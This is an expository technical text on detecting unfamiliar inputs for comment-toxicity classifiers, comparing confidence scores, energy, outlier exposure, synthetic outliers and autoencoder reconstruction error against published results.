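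The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the larger of p₁ and p₂, and a low MSP suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a simple baseline for later methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They warned against treating it as the probability that a classification is correct, because their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. A detector only needs unfamiliar inputs to score lower than familiar ones, and when a noise input was paired with a real digit, the noise had the lower MSP about 90% of the time.

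Entropy is another measure of indecision:

H = −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are tied. With two classes, entropy always falls as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rises, so both scores rank comments in the same order and have the same AUROC. A developer of a toxic-or-harmless classifier therefore gains nothing by testing both.

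The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits themselves:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂))

Lower energy is supposed to mean more familiar. Two comments can have the same MSP and very different energies:

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.090 | −4.02 |
| (9, 5) | 0.982 | 0.090 | −9.02 |

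Liu, Owens and colleagues show that log MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. That sum is about −0.02 in both rows. They argue that familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so MSP cancels useful information by adding the two. On a classifier with ten classes of images, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six unfamiliar sets. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy also separated familiar from unfamiliar text requests better than softmax scores did in systems that sort requests by purpose, though some unfamiliar requests still passed as familiar.

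With only two classes, there is less reason to expect an improvement. Some algebra splits the energy into two parts:

E = −(f₁ + f₂)/2 − log(2 cosh((f₁ − f₂)/2))

The second part depends only on the size of the difference between the logits, so on its own it would rank comments exactly as MSP does. Energy adds only the average logit, which is 2 in the first row of the table and 7 in the second. But the cross-entropy loss also depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both changes the energy by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly push the average logit higher for familiar comments. It may still be higher for them, but the developer has to check.

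Energy is a misleading measure of unfamiliarity for a classifier that computes only the single value z. Such a classifier is equivalent to one with the logits (z, 0), so its energy is −log(1 + e^z), which falls as z rises. Energy therefore ranks comments only by their predicted toxicity, and it rates the most toxic as the most familiar.

Two refinements change the inputs or weights of the classifier's last layer before computing the energy. *ReAct* (2021) caps the values that feed into that layer so that a few extreme ones don't inflate the logits. If 90% of these values are below 2 on familiar comments and a new comment produces a 7, ReAct replaces the 7 with a 2. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) keeps only the layer's weights that contribute most to the output, which removes some of the noise that unfamiliar inputs cause. Both methods were designed for images.

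An operator's access to the classifier also limits which scores they can use. They can compute MSP from any service that returns a probability, but they need the logits for the energy score and the model itself for ReAct or DICE.

### Why a classifier is confident about text it has never seen

A toxicity classifier learns to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and one strong cue is often enough to do that. Suppose a simple classifier starts from a baseline of −2 and adds a weight for each cue it recognises: 3.5 for "fool", 2.5 for "go away", −2 for "lovely", and 0 for any word it never saw in training. The comments from the earlier table then get these results:

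| Comment | z | Verdict | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a fool would write that. Go away." | 4 | Toxic | 0.982 |
| "Only a fool bakes at 78% hydration. Go away." | 4 | Toxic | 0.982 |
| "Fed the starter at 78% hydration, lovely open crumb." | −4 | Harmless | 0.982 |
| "Log off, turnip." | −2 | Harmless | 0.881 |

Only the first comment is familiar, but MSP can't distinguish it from either comment about bread. The unfamiliar words add nothing to z, so they don't reduce the classifier's confidence. Large neural classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but training rewards them for the same thing.

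The turnip comment contains no cue that the classifier recognises, so its output stays close to its baseline, which mostly reflects how common toxic comments were in training. If about one in ten was toxic, as in the Jigsaw data, the classifier gives such a comment a roughly 90% probability of being harmless. It can therefore label a comment containing a new insult as harmless with high confidence.

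Comments similar to the training data can still have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). "My own parking today was stupid, pathetic and a disgrace" contains insulting words, but the writer seems to be complaining about himself, so the classifier might give the toxic and harmless classes nearly equal probabilities. MSP measures how far a comment is from the boundary between these classes, and plenty of ordinary comments lie close to it. Annotators disagree about many of them, and a single MSP value does not distinguish this ambiguity from gaps in the training data.

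The published text experiments with MSP point in different directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a two-class classifier on full-length amateur film reviews and reached an AUROC of 95% when the unfamiliar texts were product reviews and 94% when they were snippets by professional critics. Two classes are therefore no bar to a good result, although the snippets were also much shorter, and a score based on length alone might have done well. In another test, they trained a model on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech. AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style, and the average MSP on the weblogs was 93%. Next year's comments on the same site resemble this year's even more closely, so the weblog result is probably the better guide. (Arora and colleagues compared MSP with perplexity, a result that belongs with the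 density scores below.)

### The confidence of language models used as moderators

A large language model that moderates text usually outputs its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures the confidence of nine such models by applying softmax to only the logits of the two label words. The larger of the two resulting probabilities is again a maximum softmax probability (MSP).

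They then checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are right. They used the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Even the best models had average errors of 14.4% on messages to chatbots and 11.4% on the chatbots' replies. On one test set, three of the four models they examined in detail gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. These models moderate conversations with chatbots, so the figures may not apply to news comments.

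Better calibration doesn't necessarily make confidence a better novelty score. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all the logits by the same number. With two classes, this changes the MSPs but not their order, so the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar comments stays the same. An operator who needs accurate probabilities should still calibrate the model.

Some systems have the model state its confidence in words or numbers. One of the prompts in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) tells the model to give a whole number from 0 to 10 after a verdict on hate speech. That allows only eleven values, so many comments will tie and the operator can't set a fine threshold. The moderator in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) outputs a label, a probability that the content breaks the policy, and its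 reasoning. Neither format makes the number depend on how familiar the comment is.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) raises a more serious problem. On Civil Comments, a model may be most confident about comments that divide people. A site that sends only low-confidence comments to moderators can therefore systematically hide satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from them. The paper recommends checking any confidence signal against annotator disagreement before using it to choose comments for review. That would help a site choose contested comments, but the presence or absence of disagreement doesn't show whether a comment is new.

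### Training on outliers

Instead of hoping that unfamiliar text will lower the classifier's confidence, a developer can train the classifier to respond that way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second set of texts to the training data, which they call outliers. The classifier still learns the right labels for familiar text, but on outliers it learns to split its probability evenly. With two classes, each outlier adds this term to the loss, multiplied by a chosen weight:

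−½ log p₁ − ½ log p₂

The term is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5. It rises to 2.02 when the MSP is 0.982, so training pushes the classifier toward less confident verdicts on outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. They measured detection on other kinds of text that the classifier had not seen in training. Using these outliers raised AUROC from 61.6% with plain MSP to 89.3%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unfamiliar texts, the share of reviews wrongly flagged fell from 74.9% to 27.3%. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg gave an AUROC of 90.1%, so the source of the outliers mattered little in this test.

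The choice of outliers may matter more for comments. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar text improved significantly when they edited the outliers to look more like the familiar text. Without that step, a network can reduce its loss by learning an easy difference between the two sets. A toxicity classifier trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers might learn to recognise encyclopaedic prose, which would not help it detect new insults. More varied outliers also helped in their image experiments, where outliers from 30 classes worked better than outliers from 10, though going beyond 50 added very little.

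Liu, Owens and colleagues also use outliers to train the energy score, adding a penalty when a familiar input's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below another. Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty gives the average logit a training signal. On the ten-class image task, it reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

### An "unfamiliar" class built from invented text

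Outlier exposure requires suitable outliers, which a site may not have. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model, Llama 3 70B, to write unfamiliar texts. They filtered out repetitive or malformed ones and used the rest to train a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, to classify text as harmless, toxic or unfamiliar.

The familiar data came from Civil Comments. Abbas and colleagues labelled comments with a toxicity score of 0 as harmless and those above 0.6 as toxic, and left out everything in between. They trained each model on about 6,000 texts, with roughly equal numbers per class, except where a dataset was too small. There were four unfamiliar sets:

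- GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems
- MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks
- SST-2, which consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews
- ToxiGen, the machine-generated statements about minority groups described earlier

Abbas and colleagues class the first two as far-OOD and the other two as near-OOD, although film reviews and news comments are quite different domains. For MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE, they used a two-class model trained only on Civil Comments. They also trained a three-class model on real examples from each unfamiliar dataset, to show how well detection can work when the developer already has the right outliers. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

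| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | SST-2 | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 100.0 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 78.5 | 92.3 / 54.3 | 92.8 / 65.8 |
| Energy | 96.4 / 54.8 | 80.8 / 82.8 | 70.4 / 73.3 | 84.9 / 68.7 |
| ReAct | 96.7 / 69.8 | 92.2 / 88.2 | 61.9 / 82.3 | 84.0 / 67.6 |
| DICE | 97.6 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 81.7 | 69.6 / 80.3 | 83.8 / 63.4 |
| Synthetic outliers | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 10.2 / 97.7 | 12.7 / 96.6 |
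| Real outliers | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.1 / 100.0 | 4.8 / 98.7 |

MSP's AUROC of 41.1% on mathematics problems is worse than guessing. The classifier was usually more confident about a mathematics problem than about a news comment, probably because the problems contain no abuse and are easy to classify as harmless. AUROC alone doesn't show how well a method works at a particular threshold. MSP had an AUROC of 78.5% on Python tasks, but accepted every task at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar comments. The tasks' confidence scores must have been lower than those of most comments but higher than the lowest 5%.

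Energy beat MSP on all four sets but still performed poorly, accepting 85% of ToxiGen as familiar. Synthetic outliers cut that to 12.7%. Among the ToxiGen texts that the three-class model did not flag as unfamiliar, it classified 86 as toxic and 59 as harmless. It was right about 77 of the first group, but 25 of the texts it classified as harmless were toxic, and a site would have published them without any warning.

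Adding the third class lowered accuracy on familiar comments from 92.0% to 89.3% in the ToxiGen experiment. Abbas and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping the original classifier for verdicts and training a separate two-class model to detect unfamiliar text. This detector's FPR95 was 14.5% on ToxiGen and 8.1% on SST-2, close to the three-class results. The separate detector is the safer choice for a site with a working classifier because it doesn't change existing verdicts.

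### Harder tests on BeaverTails

Abbas and colleagues also ran experiments on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and chatbot answers sorted by type of harm. The familiar texts were about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. One unfamiliar set combined sexual content with drugs and weapons, and another combined discrimination with hate speech. The mathematics and Python sets were the same as before. The cells again give FPR95, then AUROC.

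| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | Sex, drugs and weapons | Discrimination and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.4 / 81.7 | 98.6 / 76.8 | 89.7 / 72.0 | 93.4 / 53.6 |
| Energy | 47.4 / 91.8 | 34.6 / 94.5 | 92.5 / 65.9 | 92.9 / 59.0 |
| ReAct | 24.5 / 85.1 | 76.2 / 39.0 | 97.5 / 27.8 | 91.7 / 47.5 |
| DICE | 71.8 / 67.6 | 72.4 / 69.1 | 98.4 / 38.0 | 95.5 / 54.4 |
| Synthetic outliers | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 55.8 / 84.6 | 66.4 / 74.4 |
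| Real outliers | 0.2 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 22.0 / 94.5 | 50.6 / 86.4 |

In the last two columns, the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same collection and have the same format, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. These tests come closer than any of the Civil Comments tests to simulating a new kind of abuse on an existing site. With synthetic outliers, the detector still missed 56% and 66% of the unfamiliar texts. Even with real outliers, it missed 22% and 51%, which suggests that the categories overlap. For example, a question about lying to get drugs could belong to a familiar or an unfamiliar category.

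ReAct and DICE gave erratic results. On the Python tasks, energy had an AUROC of 94.5%, while ReAct, which differs only in capping some values before computing the energy, had 39.0%. Abbas and colleagues picked ReAct's cap from six candidate values and used one setting throughout. A developer using either method on text should expect to tune it and then test it on unfamiliar text not used for tuning.

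Abbas and colleagues also tested how well the scores help avoid wrong verdicts, using the smaller Llama-2 7B. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar texts, withheld verdicts on the texts with the worst scores, and measured the error rate on the rest. When they withheld 20% of verdicts in the mix of Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the detector trained on synthetic outliers removed 60% of the unfamiliar texts, while DICE removed 34%. The synthetic method also had the lowest error over the whole range of withholding rates, with an area under the curve of 0.119, compared with 0.170 for MSP.

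On BeaverTails, MSP did better, with areas of 0.167 and 0.143 against 0.173 and 0.155 for the synthetic method. In the test with sex, drugs and weapons, MSP removed only 27% of the unfamiliar texts at the 20% mark, compared with 44% for the synthetic method. It also removed familiar texts on which the classifier had low confidence. Abbas and colleagues describe those removals as mistakes, which they are if the aim is to detect novelty, but they help an operator who wants to publish fewer wrong verdicts. A site could reasonably use MSP to find doubtful verdicts and a separate detector to find unfamiliar text.

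### How much the prompts revealed about the test sets

Abbas and colleagues say that their method removes the need for real outliers. It uses no real outlier texts, but its prompts describe each test set in detail. For ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit statements about 13 minority groups, they prompt for implicitly toxic texts about minority groups, without slurs or swear words, and list the groups. For MBPP, they prompt for problems that entry-level programmers could solve, covering programming fundamentals and the standard library, which is nearly word for word the paper's description of MBPP.

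The prompt for GSM8K requires the final answer to follow the symbol "####", as it does in GSM8K itself. The paper's real and synthetic sample texts both contain the symbol. If the detector's input included those answers, a simple search for "####" could have matched the detector's perfect score.

Each main result also comes from a separate detector, trained on outliers made for that particular test. MSP and energy used no such outliers, so the comparison is between methods with very different amounts of information. The experiments mainly show that a developer who can describe a category of text can train a good detector for it without collecting examples. This would be valuable to a gaming site that is about to open a cookery forum and has no recipes yet, but it is different from detecting changes that nobody foresaw.

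One of Abbas and colleagues' additional experiments comes closer to that. A detector trained on synthetic versions of ToxiGen and GSM8K had an FPR95 of zero on MBPP without seeing any programming tasks in training. Some of what it learned from mathematics evidently carried over to code. But mathematics and code are both very different from news comments, so this is weak evidence about a shift from one kind of abuse to another. A stronger test would be to fix the prompts in advance, train one detector, and apply it to comments from later months.

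### Slang that the generator has never met

A language model cannot deliberately write examples of slang that people coined after its training ended. Llama 3 appeared in 2024, so the outliers it generates can't include an insult coined in 2026 unless the developer puts the word in the prompt. A developer who already knows the word could instead add labelled examples to the classifier's own training data, which would help it classify posts containing the word as well as flag them.

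The detector would probably classify an unknown insult such as "Log off, turnip" as familiar, because it learns whatever separates Civil Comments from the generated texts, and this insult has the length, tone and subject of an ordinary comment. None of the experiments tests such a case. The detector might still catch the insult if it had learned the limits of familiar text and treated everything beyond them as unfamiliar. Abbas and colleagues support this idea with a plot in which the synthetic texts are spread more widely around the familiar ones than the real outliers are, but the plot shows whole texts on very different subjects.

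A developer could try to train the detector to recognise new slang by asking the generator to rewrite familiar comments with made-up insults. These outliers would differ from familiar comments in only one word, so the detector could not rely on subject or style. It might instead learn to flag every unknown word, including product names and typing errors. To discourage that, the developer could add made-up names for harmless things to other comments and label those comments as familiar. The developer could then check whether the detector recognises real new slang by testing it on comments written after the generator's training ended.

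## Scoring unfamiliarity by reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The distance between the input and the copy, called the reconstruction error, can serve as a novelty score. A developer can train an autoencoder on familiar comments without collecting or generating outliers, so in principle it could respond to changes nobody foresaw. In published tests, reconstruction error often detects a change of topic, but there is little evidence that it detects new kinds of abuse.

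### From a comment to an error score

1. Turn the comment into a vector x of n numbers, as for a classifier.
2. Encode it. The first half of the network, the encoder E, maps x to a shorter vector E(x), called the code.
3. Decode it. The second half, the decoder D, maps the code back to n numbers, which form the copy x̂ = D(E(x)).
4. Measure the error, usually as the average squared difference, s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².
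5. Flag the comment if s(x) is above a threshold, such as the value that 95% of held-out familiar comments fall below.

Training adjusts both halves to minimize the average error on familiar comments. If the code were as long as the input, the network could copy any input by passing every number through unchanged. A shorter code forces it to use regularities in the training data. For instance, if two input numbers always rise and fall together, the code needs only one number for both. The method assumes that unfamiliar text lacks these regularities, so the network copies only familiar text well.

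Some autoencoders reconstruct the words themselves. At each position, the decoder gives a probability to every possible word. The reconstruction error is the average of −log p across positions, where p is the probability given to the original word.

A variational autoencoder adds a second term to the training loss. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explains that this term makes the codes follow a distribution chosen in advance, such as a bell curve in several dimensions. The developer can then also score a comment by how improbable its code is under that distribution.

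### A distant point with a perfect copy

An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct inputs that are nothing like its training data, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the familiar examples are points close to the line y = x, between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The autoencoder does best by storing the average of the two coordinates, c = (x + y)/2, and rebuilding the point as (c, c).

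| Point | Code | Copy | Squared distance to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), familiar | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (10, 10), unfamiliar | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 |

The squared distance from a point (x, y) to the line is (x − y)²/2. The point (1, −1) therefore gets a large error. The point (10, 10) is much further from the training data, but it lies exactly on the line, so its error is zero, which is smaller than that of a familiar point slightly off the line.

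Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, can have zero reconstruction error on points arbitrarily far from every training example, in any number of dimensions. Once fully trained, such a network perfectly copies every point on a flat surface that passes through the data and extends infinitely.

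Many nonlinear neural networks become linear far from their training data. In the common ReLU design, each unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches units on or off, so the network only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from one cluster and found a region well outside the cluster where the error was lower than in much of the cluster. Using units whose output levels off at extreme inputs prevented this, but when the data had two clusters, an autoencoder with these units had low error in a strip between them.

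The same failure occurs with images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of two numbers, then searched the possible codes for one that decoded to an image with a low error. They found a shape that resembles none of the three digits and has an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Because they searched for this image, the result shows that such inputs exist but not how common they are. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros and found ordinary examples of other digits with a lower error than at least 48% of new zeros.

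Bouman and Heskes found the fault with some choices of digits and random starting weights but not with others. Sometimes it disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A developer with no unfamiliar examples therefore can't be sure whether a particular autoencoder has the fault.

In a comment detector, one of the learned directions might run from polite to rude. A comment far more abusive than any in the training data could then lie further along that direction and still have a low reconstruction error, as (10, 10) did.

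### A test on new kinds of toxicity

In *Toxicity Detection in Online Comments with Limited Data*, Lübbering, Pielka and colleagues (2021) tried autoencoders on comments from a Jigsaw competition. Annotators had given each toxic comment one or more of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The researchers trained the models only on harmless comments and "toxic-only" comments, which had the toxic label and no others. They then tested whether the models recognised threats, insults and identity hate, which were absent from training.

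Each of the four test sets contained the same 10,000 harmless comments and one type of toxic comment: 1,710 toxic-only comments, 654 threats, 10,686 insults or 1,995 examples of identity hate.

The autoencoders in this experiment learned to copy toxic comments, so comments with a low reconstruction error were classified as toxic and the rest as harmless. Lübbering and colleagues report that these models generalised better than models trained to copy harmless comments. They attribute this to toxic comments sharing a fairly limited vocabulary and range of topics, which makes them more alike than harmless comments are.

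They compared four models:

- a plain network, trained as an ordinary toxic-or-harmless classifier
- an ensemble, which combines three small classifiers in a single network
- a one-class autoencoder, trained only to copy toxic comments
- an adversarially trained autoencoder, which learns to copy toxic comments well and harmless comments badly

Lübbering and colleagues do not explain how they converted comments into vectors, but the networks' sizes imply about 100 numbers per comment. The adversarially trained autoencoder compressed these to 15. They repeated the experiment with 250, 1,000 and 5,000 toxic comments in the training set, alongside 1,250, 5,000 and 60,000 harmless ones. The table gives AUPR for toxic comments, in percent.

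| Test set | Toxic examples in training | Guessing | Plain network | Ensemble | One-class autoencoder | Adversarially trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-only (known) | 250 | 14.6 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 14.4 | 47.7 |
| | 1,000 | 14.6 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 15.3 | 44.6 |
| | 5,000 | 14.6 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Threats | 250 | 6.1 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 5.7 | 65.0 |
| | 1,000 | 6.1 | 49.3 | 65.7 | 7.3 | 65.2 |
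| | 5,000 | 6.1 | 62.9 | 67.9 | 5.7 | 67.9 |
| Insults | 250 | 51.7 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 53.3 | 92.5 |
| | 1,000 | 51.7 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 56.7 | 91.4 |
| | 5,000 | 51.7 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 53.3 | 93.4 |
| Identity hate | 250 | 16.6 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 16.1 | 78.4 |
| | 1,000 | 16.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 18.3 | 76.4 |
| | 5,000 | 16.6 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 15.9 | 81.7 |

Of the four, only the one-class autoencoder relies on the method's basic assumption, and it did about as well as guessing. Even on the known type of toxicity, its AUPR was 14.4%, against 14.6% for guessing. It had evidently learned to reconstruct harmless comments about as well as toxic ones, which Lübbering and colleagues call a well-known problem when the two classes have correlated features.

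The adversarially trained autoencoder did much better, with 65.0% on threats after only 250 toxic examples, compared with 50.9% for the plain network. But it had labelled examples of both classes and learned to copy harmless comments badly, much as outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about outliers. It was really a classifier that used reconstruction error as its score, so its success is little evidence of whether autoencoders copy unfamiliar inputs badly without being trained to.

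The advantage on threats also shrank with more data. With 5,000 toxic examples, the adversarially trained autoencoder and the ensemble both scored 67.9%, while the plain network scored 62.9%. Across the nine combinations of unseen type and training size, the adversarially trained autoencoder and the ensemble were each best in four and tied in one. A site with few labelled comments might still gain from the autoencoder, but one with thousands could use an ensemble of ordinary classifiers.

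The table has no error bars, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. When the number of toxic examples rose from 250 to 1,000, the adversarially trained autoencoder got worse on three of the four test sets, by up to three points, which more data would not normally cause. With the same increase, the ensemble's score on threats rose from 47.3% to 65.7%, and Lübbering and colleagues describe the lower figure as an occasional failure. If a single training run can fail that badly, the plain network's 50.9% may also have come from an unlucky run.

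Lübbering and colleagues suggest that the models did best on insults because keywords make insults easy to detect. But AUPR also rises with the share of toxic comments, which was over half in the insult test set.

The plain network trained on 250 toxic examples scored slightly higher on threats than on toxic-only comments, the type it had trained on, although threats made up a smaller share of their test set. This suggests that the unseen types were easier to recognise. Comments in the threat set could also be labelled "insult" or "obscene", so many were probably more blatant than the mild comments in training. The experiment shows that a model trained on mild toxicity can recognise harsher toxicity, but it does not show that the model can recognise new kinds of toxicity.

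None of these models detects unfamiliar text in general. An ordinary remark about the council, a comment about bread, and an insult unlike any known toxic comment, such as "Log off, turnip", could all produce a high error, and the model would classify all three as harmless. A developer could train a second autoencoder on harmless comments and flag whatever neither model reconstructs well, but harmless comments are much harder to model than toxic ones.

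### Why comments are hard to model

Reconstruction error works best when the familiar data lie on a data manifold, a thin region of a high-dimensional space, and the autoencoder learns its shape. Handwritten zeros fit this description much better than comments do, because zeros differ mainly in slant, width and thickness, so a few numbers can describe each one.

Harmless comments can be about anything, so an autoencoder needs a code large enough to represent many subjects, such as ferries, quorum rules and football. A code that large may also let it reconstruct comments on unfamiliar subjects with little error. A shorter code would increase the error on unfamiliar comments, but also on many ordinary ones.

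Toxic and harmless comments also share most of their words and grammar. "Only a fool would write that" and "Only a poet would write that" differ by one word. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap with vectors from eight language models. Spam formed compact groups away from ordinary messages, whereas hate speech and offensive posts were scattered among normal posts. Eight standard methods for finding outliers, none of them an autoencoder, rarely exceeded an AUROC of 60% on the abusive posts. The best combination of model and method reached 64% on hate speech and 56% on offensive posts, compared with 96% on email spam. The test sets contained only 124 hateful and 21 offensive posts, so the figures for abusive posts are uncertain, especially the one for offensive posts.

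When an autoencoder rebuilds a comment, the effect of one unfamiliar word on the average error depends on the comment's length. Suppose an ordinary word has an error of 0.5 and an unknown insult has an error of 6. In a comment of twenty words, the insult raises the average only from 0.5 to about 0.8. In a comment of four words, it raises the average to about 1.9, but so would a rare surname or a typing error with the same word error. Using the highest word error instead of the average would make the insult detectable in long comments, but it would also flag every unknown name. The error also doesn't reflect meaning well. If the decoder gives "fool" a low probability, the error is the same whether it gave a high probability to "idiot" or to "friend".

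Finally, a strong decoder can reproduce almost any text. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of attacks on image systems, measures how closely three text autoencoders reproduce written instructions for finding objects in pictures. SONAR, a general-purpose model, scored 0.88 on ROUGE-L, where 1 means an identical word sequence, and the other two scored about 0.2. *SPARTA* does not test novelty detection, but its results suggest that an autoencoder as good as SONAR may leave too little error on unfamiliar comments to flag them, while a poor one makes large errors on familiar comments too.

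Text experiments directly support parts of this account: abusive posts lie among ordinary ones, a one-class autoencoder failed on toxic comments, and a strong decoder reproduces sentences closely. The evidence that inputs far from the training data can have a very small error comes from synthetic points and images. Bouman and Heskes' proof for linear autoencoders applies to any vectors, including those made from comments, but it doesn't show that real comments produce vectors at those distant points.

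### Topic and attitude

More recent text experiments apply autoencoders to vectors from large language models. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested ten outlier detectors with 33 ways of turning text into vectors, training each detector only on familiar text. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, averaged over all the vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) is in effect a linear autoencoder, and the nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text to the third-closest training text.

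| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Autoencoder | PCA | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries on athletes | Entries in four other categories | 95.8 | 88.7 | 95.1 |
| Emails from two Enron accounts | Emails from many other accounts | 87.5 | 65.7 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 75.1 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Positive sentences about films | Negative sentences about films | 71.1 | 57.6 | 68.9 |
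| Posts from 19 newsgroups | For-sale notices | 57.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 53.9 | 48.0 | 56.8 |

The autoencoder was very good at distinguishing text about athletes from text about other subjects, but it performed close to chance at distinguishing positive from negative film reviews, which share a subject but differ in attitude. None of the datasets consists of toxic comments, but the contrast is discouraging for moderation because new forms of hostility can concern familiar subjects.

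The for-sale notices are an exception, because the autoencoder reached only 57.3% even though they differ in topic. The familiar text in that test came from 19 newsgroups on very different subjects, so the result fits the idea that varied familiar text is hard to model. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoder did no better, at 56.3%, when the familiar text was all psychology abstracts and the unfamiliar text came from other sciences.

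Xiao and Fan also showed 100 familiar texts to a language model, Mistral 7B, and asked it to rate how abnormal new texts were. They compared this with an autoencoder trained on 1,000 texts, using vectors from a version of the same model. The prompt reached an AUROC of 73.1% on negative film reviews and 82.1% on negative sentences, while the autoencoder reached 54.0% and 55.6%. But in the test with athletes, the prompt scored 50.2% and the autoencoder nearly 100%. Prompting was not dependable on the film reviews either, as Llama 3 scored exactly 50.0%, probably because it gave them all the same rating. Both language models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. The results still suggest that a site could use reconstruction error to find new subjects and a prompted model to look for changes in attitude.

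Reconstruction error can also respond to style when the content stays the same. *Style Extraction on Text Embeddings Using VAE and Parallel Dataset* (2025) trains variational autoencoders on sentence vectors from one English Bible, the American Standard Version of 1901, and applies them to other translations. The Coverdale Bible of 1535 was the easiest to tell apart in all 36 settings. The Geneva Bible of 1560 was generally harder to tell apart than even a modern translation, and was generally the hardest overall, so the error did not simply grow with the distance in time. For a toxicity classifier, a change in style like this is mostly background shift.

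### Attempts to repair the method

One proposed fix is to compress the input more, so that the code can represent only familiar inputs. Denouden and colleagues tested codes of different lengths on handwritten digits, training each autoencoder on one digit and treating the other nine as unfamiliar. The table gives FPR95, in percent, for scoring by reconstruction error alone.

| Familiar digit | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
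|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 19.6 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Long codes worked badly for both digits, but the shortest code was not the best. The best length for zeros was eight numbers, but an eight-number code for 2s accepted almost all other digits as familiar. A developer needs unfamiliar examples to find the right length, which removes much of the method's appeal. Even a very short code doesn't guarantee safety, since Bouman and Heskes found their strange digit with a code of only two numbers.

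The second repair adds the distance between an input's code and the familiar codes to the reconstruction error. In the earlier example, the familiar codes lie between 0 and 1. If their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3, the code of (10, 10) is about 32 standard deviations from the mean, so the distance detects this point even though the error did not. The point (1, −1) has an ordinary code of 0 but a large error. The sum of the two measures therefore detects both points.

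Denouden and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code is from the centre of the familiar codes in units of their spread:

novelty(x) = α · distance(E(x)) + β · error(x)

Denouden and colleagues set α and β so that the two measures vary equally on held-out familiar images, which requires no unfamiliar ones. The combined score lowered FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 8, it fell from 99.8% to 62.5%, a large improvement but still a poor result. For the digit 5, it rose from 27.2% to 65.6%. They chose the code lengths that suited reconstruction error alone, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of combining the measures.

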